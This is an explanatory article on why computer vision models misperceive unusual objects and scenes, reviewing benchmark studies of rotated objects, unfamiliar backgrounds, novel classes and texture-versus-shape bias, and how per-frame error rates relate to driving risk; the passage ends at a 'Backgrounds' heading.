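# How vision models fail on unfamiliar objects and scenes, and how often this happens in driving compared with human drivers

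## What is an out-of-distribution image, and what counts as a perception error?

Computer vision models are programs that report what a picture contains. Engineers train most of them by collecting a large number of pictures, labeling each with the correct answer, and letting an algorithm adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The model usually works well on new pictures that resemble the training pictures, but on others it makes errors, including some that few people would make. Automated vehicles and many driver-assistance features use these models to find other vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles, and vehicles regularly encounter things on the road that no training collection includes. Human drivers also fail to perceive things in front of them, so the models' failures are hard to judge without comparing them with people's.

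### From pixels to probabilities

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. An image classifier takes in this grid and computes one score for each category, or class, that it can name. The scores (practitioners call them logits) can be of any size and either sign. A last function, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. In the notation of *Neural Clamping* (2022), a paper on correcting the confidence of classifiers, a model with K classes and scores z₁ to z_K gives class k the probability

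$$\sigma(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model outputs the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Suppose a classifier has only three classes, car, bus and truck, and gives them scores of 4, 2 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives 86.7% for car, 11.7% for bus and 1.6% for truck.

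Because the formula's probabilities always add up to one over the classes on the list, a photograph of a camel also comes out as some mixture of car, bus and truck. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of −6, −8 and −10 give the same 86.7% as 4, 2 and 0, and a picture that fits every class badly can get the same confidence as one that fits a class well. A confidence of 86.7% therefore doesn't guarantee that the network is right 86.7% of the time, and experiments in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that confidence and accuracy do differ in modern networks.

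How a model computes its scores depends on its architecture. A convolutional network slides small grids of learned numbers, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The sum is high where the picture matches the filter's pattern, so each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Each later layer runs its own filters over the previous layer's maps, until a final layer combines the last maps into one score per class. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the frame.

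*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard design of the vision transformer. The model cuts a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each. It converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position, and places one extra vector, which belongs to no patch, at the front. Each layer then applies self-attention, which updates every vector with a weighted mix of all the others. After the last layer, the extra vector summarizes the whole picture, and a small network turns it into class scores.

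A transformer can therefore relate a wheel at one edge of the picture to a bumper at the other in its very first layer, whereas a convolutional network connects distant regions only after several layers. However, the transformer's position vectors start out with no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn the layout of pictures from scratch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy. After training on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, their transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 to 300 million training pictures, the transformers matched or beat the convolutional networks. These results come from standard benchmarks and don't show how well either design performs on unfamiliar pictures.

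### Naming, boxing and labelling pixels

Image classification assigns one label to a whole image. Driving also requires locating objects, so driving systems rely on two other tasks. Object detection draws a rectangular box around each object it finds and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel with a class, such as road, pavement or vehicle. Similar methods work on data from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and radar.

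An unfamiliar object causes different errors in different tasks. A classifier has to give it a wrong label. A segmentation model has to assign its pixels a label from a fixed list, possibly "road". A detector can mislabel the object or miss it entirely. If the detector draws no box, the object is missing from the vehicle's representation of the street. In their 2022 survey, *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner call detectors closed-set if they can find only the classes in their training data. Open-set detectors add an "unknown" label.

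### When an input is out of distribution

Most models are trained on the assumption that the images they process in use will come from the same distribution as their training images. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the closed-world assumption. A distribution here is how probable each combination of image and label is. An image is out of distribution (OOD) when images of its kind were rare or absent in the training data.

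A model trained to recognize buses has the correct label available for a bus lying on its side, but the bus looks unlike those in its training images. This is an example of covariate shift, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), while the correct label for a given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. A whole scene can also shift, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.

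A light aircraft that has come down on a motorway poses another problem. If the training set had no aircraft, none of the model's labels is correct, however clear the view. This is a novel-class input, and much of the literature calls the situation semantic shift. Real training sets can have this gap. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) point out in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, contains neither aircraft nor bad weather.

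Some objects do appear in the training data, but only rarely. A horse-drawn carriage might appear in a dozen pictures out of a million. It has a label and its appearance is not strictly new, but the model has had very few examples to learn from. Whether to call the carriage OOD is a matter of degree. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as an input whose probability under the training data is approximately zero, without setting a cut-off. Carriages, ladders and loose livestock are each rare, but there are a great many such kinds. Together they make up the "long tail" that, according to Bogdoll and colleagues, many regard as the core obstacle to putting automated vehicles on the road in large numbers.

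*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new categories and new appearances as independent axes, so an image can be unfamiliar in both ways. An aircraft on a foggy motorway at night would be far from typical training images on both axes. Researchers also use the term "OOD" loosely. Research on OOD detection concentrates on new classes, as Yang and colleagues note, so a paper that reports good results on "OOD inputs" may not have tested known classes with an unusual appearance, such as an overturned bus.

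An image is out of distribution (OOD) only relative to a particular training set. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an earlier taxonomy of driving anomalies includes traffic jams, although the automated systems sold by BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Similarly, once engineers add images of fog to the training set, fog is no longer a corner case for the next model. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains that OOD status depends on the task and the training data, not on the network, so it is separate from error, and a model may get an OOD image right and an in-distribution one wrong. Outsiders seldom have access to a carmaker's training data, so after a crash they can usually establish that an object was unusual, but not that it was OOD for that car.

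The term "out-of-distribution" loses most of its meaning when applied to people. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) observe that humans have no finite, controlled training distribution, only a lifetime of varied experience. Nobody can check whether a given driver has ever seen a bus on its side. Xu and colleagues instead use a scale of how hard an image is for people, which is different from how unfamiliar it is. A comparison between human drivers and automated cars is sounder if it starts with objects and scenes that are unusual on the road, regardless of who is driving.

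### What counts as a perception error

A detector has to get both the name and the place right, and it can go wrong in several ways.

| Error | What happens | Road example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The system finds an object and assigns the wrong class | It reports a cyclist as a pedestrian |
| Missed detection | An object is present and the system reports nothing | It reports an empty lane where a tyre is lying |
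| False detection | The system reports an object that is not there | It reports a car where there is only a shadow |
| Wrong position | The system finds and names an object but misplaces it | It places a stopped truck 20 metres too far away |

To count such errors, testers need a rule for when a reported box matches a real object. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for this purpose, uses intersection over union: the area shared by the reported box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover. A detection is correct if it has the right class and the ratio exceeds 0.5. If the class is right but the ratio is between 0.1 and 0.5, the position is wrong. If the ratio is below 0.1 for every object in the image, the detection is false. The 0.5 threshold is fairly forgiving, since a box of exactly the right size can be shifted sideways by almost a third of its width and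 still pass. The toolbox has further categories for duplicate boxes and for boxes with both the wrong class and the wrong position. One mistake can also be counted twice, because a truck labeled "car" is both a false car and a missing truck.

On the road, distance and speed matter more than overlap in the image. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), which models the mean time between failures of automated vehicles, therefore groups errors by their effect on apparent danger. It groups missing the car ahead with perceiving it as farther away or faster than it is, because any of these errors can leave the vehicle coasting when it should brake. A phantom car, or a real one that seems closer than it is, can trigger a needless emergency stop. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls the dangerous versions of these errors a "miss" and a "ghost",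 and sets a goal of a one-in-a-billion probability per hour that they cause an accident.

Many perception errors have no such effect, so a raw count of them is a poor measure of danger. For example, a phantom object in the next lane may not change how the vehicle drives. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored errors on two driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, by measures such as the braking or steering each error would require. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds, though other thresholds would give different shares. The researchers warn that the scores do not replace tests in which the vehicle responds to its own errors.

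A perception error also differs from a wrong decision based on a correct perception. Automated vehicles typically perceive, then plan, then act. If a vehicle detects a pedestrian at the kerb, locates her correctly and fails to yield, the fault lies in planning. If it never detected her, the fault lies in perception, and the planner may have worked as designed. The two collisions can look identical to a bystander, so investigators need the vehicle's logs to tell them apart. In the mathematical model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), accident risk depended most on failures of the driving policy, mostly after correct detection. This result follows from the model's assumption that perception rarely fails, so it is not a finding about real cars, but it illustrates why the number of crashes does not measure the number of misperceptions.

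### From error rates to miles

How often a driver, human or automated, misperceives something unusual depends on two quantities:

errors per mile = exposure rate × conditional error rate

The exposure rate is the number of unusual objects or scenes the driver encounters per mile. The conditional error rate is the share of those encounters in which the driver misperceives the object or scene. Multiplying the two gives the number of errors per mile. For example, a hypothetical driver who has one such encounter every 2,000 miles and a 5% error rate would make one error every 40,000 miles.

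A vehicle that errs in half of its encounters but has only one encounter every 20,000 miles also makes one error per 40,000 miles. An operator can therefore lower its errors per mile without improving perception. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes how this could happen if a detector performs poorly on busy roads and the vehicle's policy is to avoid them, which changes exposure but not the detector. The paper's formula has a third factor, the probability that a misperception ends in a crash. If that were one in ten (again an invented number), the example would yield one crash per 400,000 miles.

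The total error rate per mile is the sum of the rates from each kind of encounter, so a high error rate on a very rare object may matter less than a modest one on a fairly common object. Suppose the vehicle also meets an overturned truck once every 100,000 miles and misperceives it half the time. This adds one error per 200,000 miles, a fifth of what the more common, easier encounters add.

The conditional error rate applies to whole encounters, while tests of perception systems often count single frames. The per-frame rate alone doesn't determine how often a detector misses an object throughout an encounter, because that also depends on whether the misses are correlated. Suppose an object stays in view for five seconds, a camera records it at ten frames per second, and the detector misses it in 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, 92% of encounters would include at least one miss,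 but a miss in all 50 frames would practically never occur. If they were perfectly correlated, so that the detector finds a given object either always or never, it would miss 5% of objects in all 50 frames.

There is good reason to expect errors on unfamiliar objects to be correlated across frames, because whatever makes an overturned bus hard to detect in one frame is still there in the next. Salay and colleagues consider it fair to treat errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, but they note that the reflective surface of an oncoming car causes the same problem throughout. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) recommends assuming that successive errors in estimating distance are correlated unless there are strong arguments against it.

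The danger to a vehicle comes from a long run of missed detections. In a worked case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a vehicle approaches a stopped car. Its tracker, the software that keeps a record of objects between frames, drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred in 5% of frames, a given run of 14 would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. If a single cause persists across frames, it only has to last 1.4 seconds at ten frames per second to produce the same run. Experiments in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also show that the length of a run matters. When one vehicle followed another, detecting it in more than about 75% of frames did not reduce collisions further, while the length of the gaps in detection had a much larger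 effect. An error rate measured on still photographs, or on single frames from a drive, therefore cannot be used in the exposure formula without adjustment.

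## What mistakes do vision models make on unusual objects and scenes?

The best-known experiments on unusual images date from 2018 to 2022. Most tested classifiers trained on ImageNet on single still pictures, so the errors they counted were wrong labels. Only a few also tested a detector. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, but these experiments still show most clearly how recognition goes wrong.

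### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Photos of buses usually show them upright, from the front or the side. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested other poses using a renderer, software that draws a 3D model from any angle. They selected the best 30 of about 100 models, including 20 vehicles and ten other street objects, such as a traffic light and a park bench. Their main classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network from Google that correctly classifies 77% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. It scored 83% on 36 conventional views of each object, so the computer graphics themselves did not lower its accuracy.

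Alcorn and colleagues then rotated each object to random angles about all three axes, moved it to a random position in the camera's view, and rendered it on a plain grey background. For the median object, Inception-v3 gave the right label in 3.09% of these poses. Its wrong answers included 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The median object received 240 different wrong labels with confidence above 70%.

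Small turns could cause errors. In tests that changed one angle at a time from a pose the network recognised, a random new pitch (a nose-up or nose-down tilt) led to a wrong label in 83% of trials. The smallest pitch change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees.

The 3% figure depends heavily on how the researchers sampled the poses. They drew angles uniformly, so an upside-down bus counted as much as an upright one. They also varied the distance, and the correct answers clustered where the object was close to the camera. Small size rather than rotation therefore probably caused some of the errors.

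Other networks made similar errors. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 pictures that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence and showed them to two other ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Both mislabelled more than 99% of them. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different image collection, failed on 75.5% of the pictures of the 13 objects that it could be tested on. It identified the school bus in 4 of 1,350 pictures and the umbrella in 907. Inception-v3 also made errors on real photographs. The team collected 150 internet photographs that it had mislabelled and recreated them in the renderer. The network also mislabelled 98.3% of the recreations of photographs that looked unlike ImageNet pictures.

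Adding the failures to the training data helped only with the objects shown in them. After AlexNet had trained on random poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error rate on seven objects left out of training was still 89.2%.

Four years later, in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) repeated the exercise with 38 newer networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They rendered 27,540 pictures of 17 objects, turning each object about one axis at a time. On average, accuracy was 29.5 percentage points lower on unusual poses than on poses within 10 degrees of upright. The drop ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points, depending on the network.

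The network that lost the least accuracy was Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images. It recognized a forklift very well in all orientations, but it mistook a tank turned by 90 degrees for a shield, and a cannon at the same angle for a harp or a guillotine. It also mistook a chair for a plow and, in many poses, a bicycle for a unicycle. Abbas and Deny judged that a person would probably avoid these mistakes. They considered others excusable, such as naming the wrong species of shark when the pose hid a hammerhead's head.

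Accuracy fell further when objects were unusual in more than one way. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects about all three axes and also resized them, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points from the upright baseline, and the best network got 75% right. For most networks, accuracy on these objects was close to the accuracy on rotated objects multiplied by the accuracy on resized ones. By this rule, a network that is right on 90% of rotated objects and 80% of resized ones (invented numbers) would be right on 72% of objects that are both. Tests that vary one thing at a time therefore understate the errors on objects that are unusual in several ways, such as a small, distant, overturned truck.

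Accuracy fell much less in a test with real objects. Abbas and Deny tested networks on about 10,000 frames from videos that people had made while walking around everyday objects, and on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower on the video frames, and four networks trained on very large collections did nearly as well on the frames as on the photographs. Abbas and Deny suggest that the drop may have been smaller because people walking around an object, such as a chair, see it from many sides but seldom from underneath.

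Early vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text, failed in similar ways. *Objaverse* (2022) tested CLIP, a model that names a picture by choosing the best-fitting caption, on objects in random orientations. One version named 21.4% of single views correctly, and it named 43.9% of objects correctly in at least one of 12 views. Part of this gap would exist even if orientation caused no difficulty, because 12 attempts give more chances than one.

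### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

Models can also fail to recognise an object in a normal pose because of where it is. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, on photographs of cows. Clarifai labelled cows in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". In another seaside photograph, its most specific label for the animal was "mammal", at 96%.

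Three photographs are weak evidence, so the researchers ran a controlled test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when they sense heat or motion. They trained Inception-v3 to name 15 kinds of animal using pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and at nine sites not used in training. All the sites were in the American Southwest and had a similar mix of species.

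| What the classifier received | Error rate at familiar sites | Error rate at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the area around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| The same area, with credit if any frame in a burst was right | 5.5% | 12.1% |

In every version of the test, the error rate at new sites was 1.9 to 2.4 times the rate at familiar ones. This was true even when the researchers cropped out most of the scenery, so unfamiliar backgrounds cannot be the only cause. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differed between sites. In one burst of images from a new site, a bobcat stood in a pose that was new to the network, which classified it as a raccoon with 84% confidence. The rest of the burst was of little use because the next frame showed only a blurred tail and the last was empty.

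When Beery and colleagues used all the training pictures from each site instead of a quarter of them, accuracy on cropped pictures of animals at new sites rose only from 80.6% to 83.4%. They estimated that the network needed about 20 times as many examples of an animal to reach the same error rate at a new site as at a familiar one, although the lines behind this estimate fit the data loosely.

Moving to new sites reduced detection accuracy less than naming accuracy. A detector scored about 77 at familiar sites and 71 at new ones on mean average precision, a standard measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and false detections. When it could use the most confident detection from a whole burst of images, it scored about 85 at both. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the dataset, testing a model on it and on pictures from the African savanna.

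*ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, tests vision models on household objects. Models can exploit regularities in photographs from the internet, where chairs, for instance, are usually upright and indoors. To remove these regularities, the researchers had crowd workers photograph objects against randomly assigned backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. The collection has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories and is meant only for testing. Models performed 40% to 45% worse on *ObjectNet* than on other benchmarks.

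How much of this loss came from strange views is open to dispute. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argues that many of the pictures show several objects in a cluttered scene, while the test requires a single label. A model that names the table under a teapot gets no credit if the expected label is "teapot". *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that performance improved by 20% to 30% when researchers gave the classifiers only the area around the intended object. If this improvement and the original loss are both in percentage points, clutter accounts for roughly half of the loss or more. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) adds that the models had trained on tidier pictures, but still describes ObjectNet as a valuable test. Cameras in use also face clutter, so the loss is real, but the test doesn't separate failures to pick out the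 right object from failures to recognise it.

### Photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 natural photographs that a standard network had already misclassified. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built it from pictures that users had tagged on sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, so that any error would be serious. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ten different crops of every picture. If either version got any crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they removed the picture. Graduate students picked clear photographs of a single class from those that remained, and the team estimates that such students name about 90% of the final set correctly.

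The pictures often show ordinary things. Classifiers labelled several frames of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". After viewing tens of thousands of candidate images, the researchers also noticed recurring mistakes in which networks relied on background and texture cues. Networks extended a category too far, labelling thin radiating lines as a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders), or named an object that often appears alongside the one pictured, such as a hummingbird when only the feeder was there.

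ResNet-50, retrained from scratch, classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A images correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on normal pictures of the same 200 classes. Larger and newer networks did better but still did poorly. ResNet-152 reached 6.1%, and DeiT-base, the best vision transformer in the paper, reached 28.2%.

These scores are a poor measure of how often a classifier fails in general. For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs, of which 8,925 (11%) passed the filter. A limit on how often the same confusion could appear cut these to 1,452, and the students selected 80. ResNet-50 is wrong on about 98% of ImageNet-A, but its error rate on the original dragonfly downloads was almost certainly far lower. The exact rate is unknown because the filter discarded a picture if even one crop was classified correctly, and because some of the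 pictures that passed may have been unclear or wrongly tagged.

If a test keeps only the pictures a model gets wrong, that model will get a terrible score however good it is. A classifier that errs on one picture in a thousand still gets 10,000 wrong out of ten million, and its score on those 10,000 is zero. A classifier that errs on one picture in three would also score zero on its own failures.

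The scores of other networks are more informative, because the filter didn't use those networks. A network that was as accurate as ResNet-50 overall but made unrelated mistakes would score around 90% on ImageNet-A, the same as on normal pictures. The actual scores were mostly below 30%, so networks of that period failed on many of the same pictures. Combining several of them would therefore have given less protection than their separate error rates suggest. Part of a newer model's lead over ResNet-50 on this test comes from the filter, which selected pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong.

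The other test sets also depend on choices about which images to include, though the selection was less extreme. Alcorn and colleagues gave every orientation equal weight, Abbas and Deny left out upright poses, and Barbu and colleagues randomised viewpoints, including ones people seldom choose. Beery and colleagues came closest to natural conditions because they tested on images recorded by cameras at the sites. Their 41% is an observed error frequency, but only for one 2018 network, at nine sites, on frames that contained an animal. Each of these results is a conditional error rate in the exposure formula, measured on a particular set of pictures. None includes an exposure rate, so none can be converted into errors per mile or per day.

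### Objects that belong to no known category

Hendrycks and colleagues also built a companion set, ImageNet-O, with pictures from classes that standard models are not trained on. They started from a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, removed the 1,000 that standard models learn, and kept 2,000 clear pictures that ResNet-50 had labeled with high confidence as one of the 1,000 removed classes. One of the new classes is Tyrannosaurus rex, although the standard 1,000 do include Triceratops.

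Accuracy can't be measured on this set because every label the models can choose is wrong. The researchers instead tested whether the models were less confident about unknown objects than about known ones. For ResNet-50 and several similar networks, confidence separated the two groups about as well as chance. ResNet-50's result is largely due to how the set was made, since it contains only pictures that ResNet-50 was confident about. The more informative result is that networks not used to select the pictures did only slightly better.

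### Where the models of 2025 and 2026 stand

Some new models still do badly on the old tests. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) trained several vision-language models on 12 million captioned pictures, and five of them scored between 12.0% and 16.3% on ImageNet-A. The researchers kept the models and the training set modest to compare designs, so these scores don't show how well the largest models of 2026 perform. The evidence on leading models comes from other tests, whose results can't be compared directly with the earlier scores.

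The most detailed comparison over time is Murlidaran and Eckstein's *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (July 2026). They had nine models released between 2017 and 2025 describe 200 pictures. Half came from MS-COCO, a standard collection of mostly simple scenes, and half were film frames showing complicated social situations. Twenty people described each picture, and 50 others voted for the best description, which served as the reference. The researchers scored every other description by how close its meaning was to the reference, using a language model's numerical representation of each sentence.

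On the film frames, the four older models did worse than the lowest-ranked human descriptions. The five newer models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the highest-ranked human descriptions and did about equally well on both halves. Because the newer models might have seen the film frames in training, Murlidaran and Eckstein repeated the test with 100 pictures that had never been online and got similar results.

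They also sorted the errors into five types:

- In a detection error, the model fails to find a relevant object. The 2017 model overlooked a flashlight.
- In a recognition error, it finds something but misnames it. The 2017 model took a doorway for a mirror, and an early Gemini model took a wall lamp for a second gun.
- In a hallucination, it mentions something that is not there. The 2017 model added a frisbee to one scene.
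- In a scene understanding error, it recognises a relevant object but leaves it out of the description. Gemini did this with a hospital ward.
- In a spatial dependence error, its description depends on different parts of the picture than people's descriptions do. The researchers tested this by covering a third of the picture at a time.

The first four types had almost disappeared in the newer models. Only the fifth remained common, and it did the least harm to the descriptions. Descriptions with no identified error had an average similarity to the reference of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for those with a spatial dependence error and about 0.4 for those with a detection error, recognition error or hallucination.

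This is strong evidence of progress on socially complex scenes like these film frames, but weaker evidence of progress on unusual objects. The researchers did not choose the frames for strange poses or rare objects. An object also counted as relevant only if it appeared in the reference description, which was a short statement of what was going on, so a model could overlook a small object on the floor without penalty.

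The method was also more lenient on the newer models. For the older models, the researchers could inspect the boxes drawn by the built-in detector. The newer models don't give outsiders this access, so the researchers looked for pictures where a model's description differed from the human ones and then asked pointed questions, such as whether a person next to a wall was holding something. A model that identified the object only after this hint was not counted as making a detection error. Part of the measured decline may therefore come from this change in method. Murlidaran and Eckstein warn against concluding that these models match people on all perceptual tasks, and they cite earlier work that found weaknesses in judging orientation, counting and spatial relations.

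Models still make errors on harder tasks. In *What's in Common?*, most of the multimodal models tested easily recognized objects in a single picture. When asked which objects several scenes shared, the best model scored 35%, and 1% on a more complex version. The models also reported objects that weren't there more often when the scenes contained similar objects.

*AdaLoop* (October 2026) reports results for current leading models on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws, paper folding and counting points. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the in-distribution puzzles and 80.6% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. The puzzles are drawings, not photographs, so these results don't show how the same models would label an overturned bus. The OOD puzzles were harder for these models but not necessarily less familiar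 to them, because the companies' training data is not public and the split presumably reflects the puzzle collection's own training set.

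## Why do vision models fail on unfamiliar images?

### Training rewards any cue that works

Training rewards a classifier for correct labels, regardless of how it arrives at them. If most training pictures of cows also show grass, a model can get nearly all of them right by detecting grass, but it will fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call such rules shortcuts (*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). Standard tests don't expose a shortcut because they use new pictures of the same kind as the training pictures, and the shortcut fails only on pictures of a different kind.

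In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures marked shape as the intended rule. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which runs the same filters over the whole picture, could not have learned this shortcut.

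Similar failures happen with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess fairly well based on how common pneumonia was there.

Shortcut learning is a broad explanation with little predictive power by itself. It doesn't specify which cue a model will pick up, and a rule counts as a shortcut only if it differs from what people intended the model to learn. To explain particular errors, researchers have to identify the cue. They have studied texture and background most closely.

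### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. All four networks in the study classified these source pictures correctly. The researchers then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures, including a cat with elephant skin.

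People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers converted the networks' answers to the same 16 categories and calculated a score called shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape} + \text{answers matching the texture}}$$

ResNet-50 labelled an image of a cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched one or the other. This percentage, called shape bias, was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

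One likely reason is that a network can do well on ImageNet without using overall shape. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right label in its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the normal version.

To test whether the training pictures caused the bias, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The convolutional design therefore doesn't make the texture preference unavoidable. The retrained network was less accurate on ordinary pictures but performed better on almost every kind of image distortion they tried, except blurring. A version trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on the originals scored 76.7% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the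 standard network.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise this test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. Restricting the answers to 16 categories also hides how badly networks do on these pictures. When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet labels, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. People also had trouble, especially with textures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, participants scored 0.73 when naming the shapes and 0.29 when naming the textures. People may therefore have favoured shape partly because the textures were hard to recognise.

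Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three further problems. Style transfer applied the texture to the background as well as the object, so more of the picture matched the texture label. It also copied small pieces of outline along with the texture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

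Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A coarse grid disrupts the overall outline, and a finer one also breaks up local shapes, such as a wheel or an ear. They reduced texture by smoothing fine surface detail while keeping strong edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

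| Observer | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

Breaking up local shapes in images reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than smoothing textures did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance considerably.

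However, the two treatments weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, whereas the fine shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. This must account for some of the difference between the columns. Also, a ResNet-50 had classified most of the test pictures with high confidence, so the results may not carry over to harder pictures. The experiment is strong evidence that local shape matters, but weaker evidence that texture doesn't.

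Later models score much higher on the original cue-conflict test. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested three image generators as classifiers and reports a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, close to the human average of 96%. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), vision-language models leaned towards shape by default, but asking for the "shape" or the "texture" shifted their answers. However, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image models still mostly followed texture on a small cue-conflict set, and that training with language moved them towards shape.

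### Backgrounds

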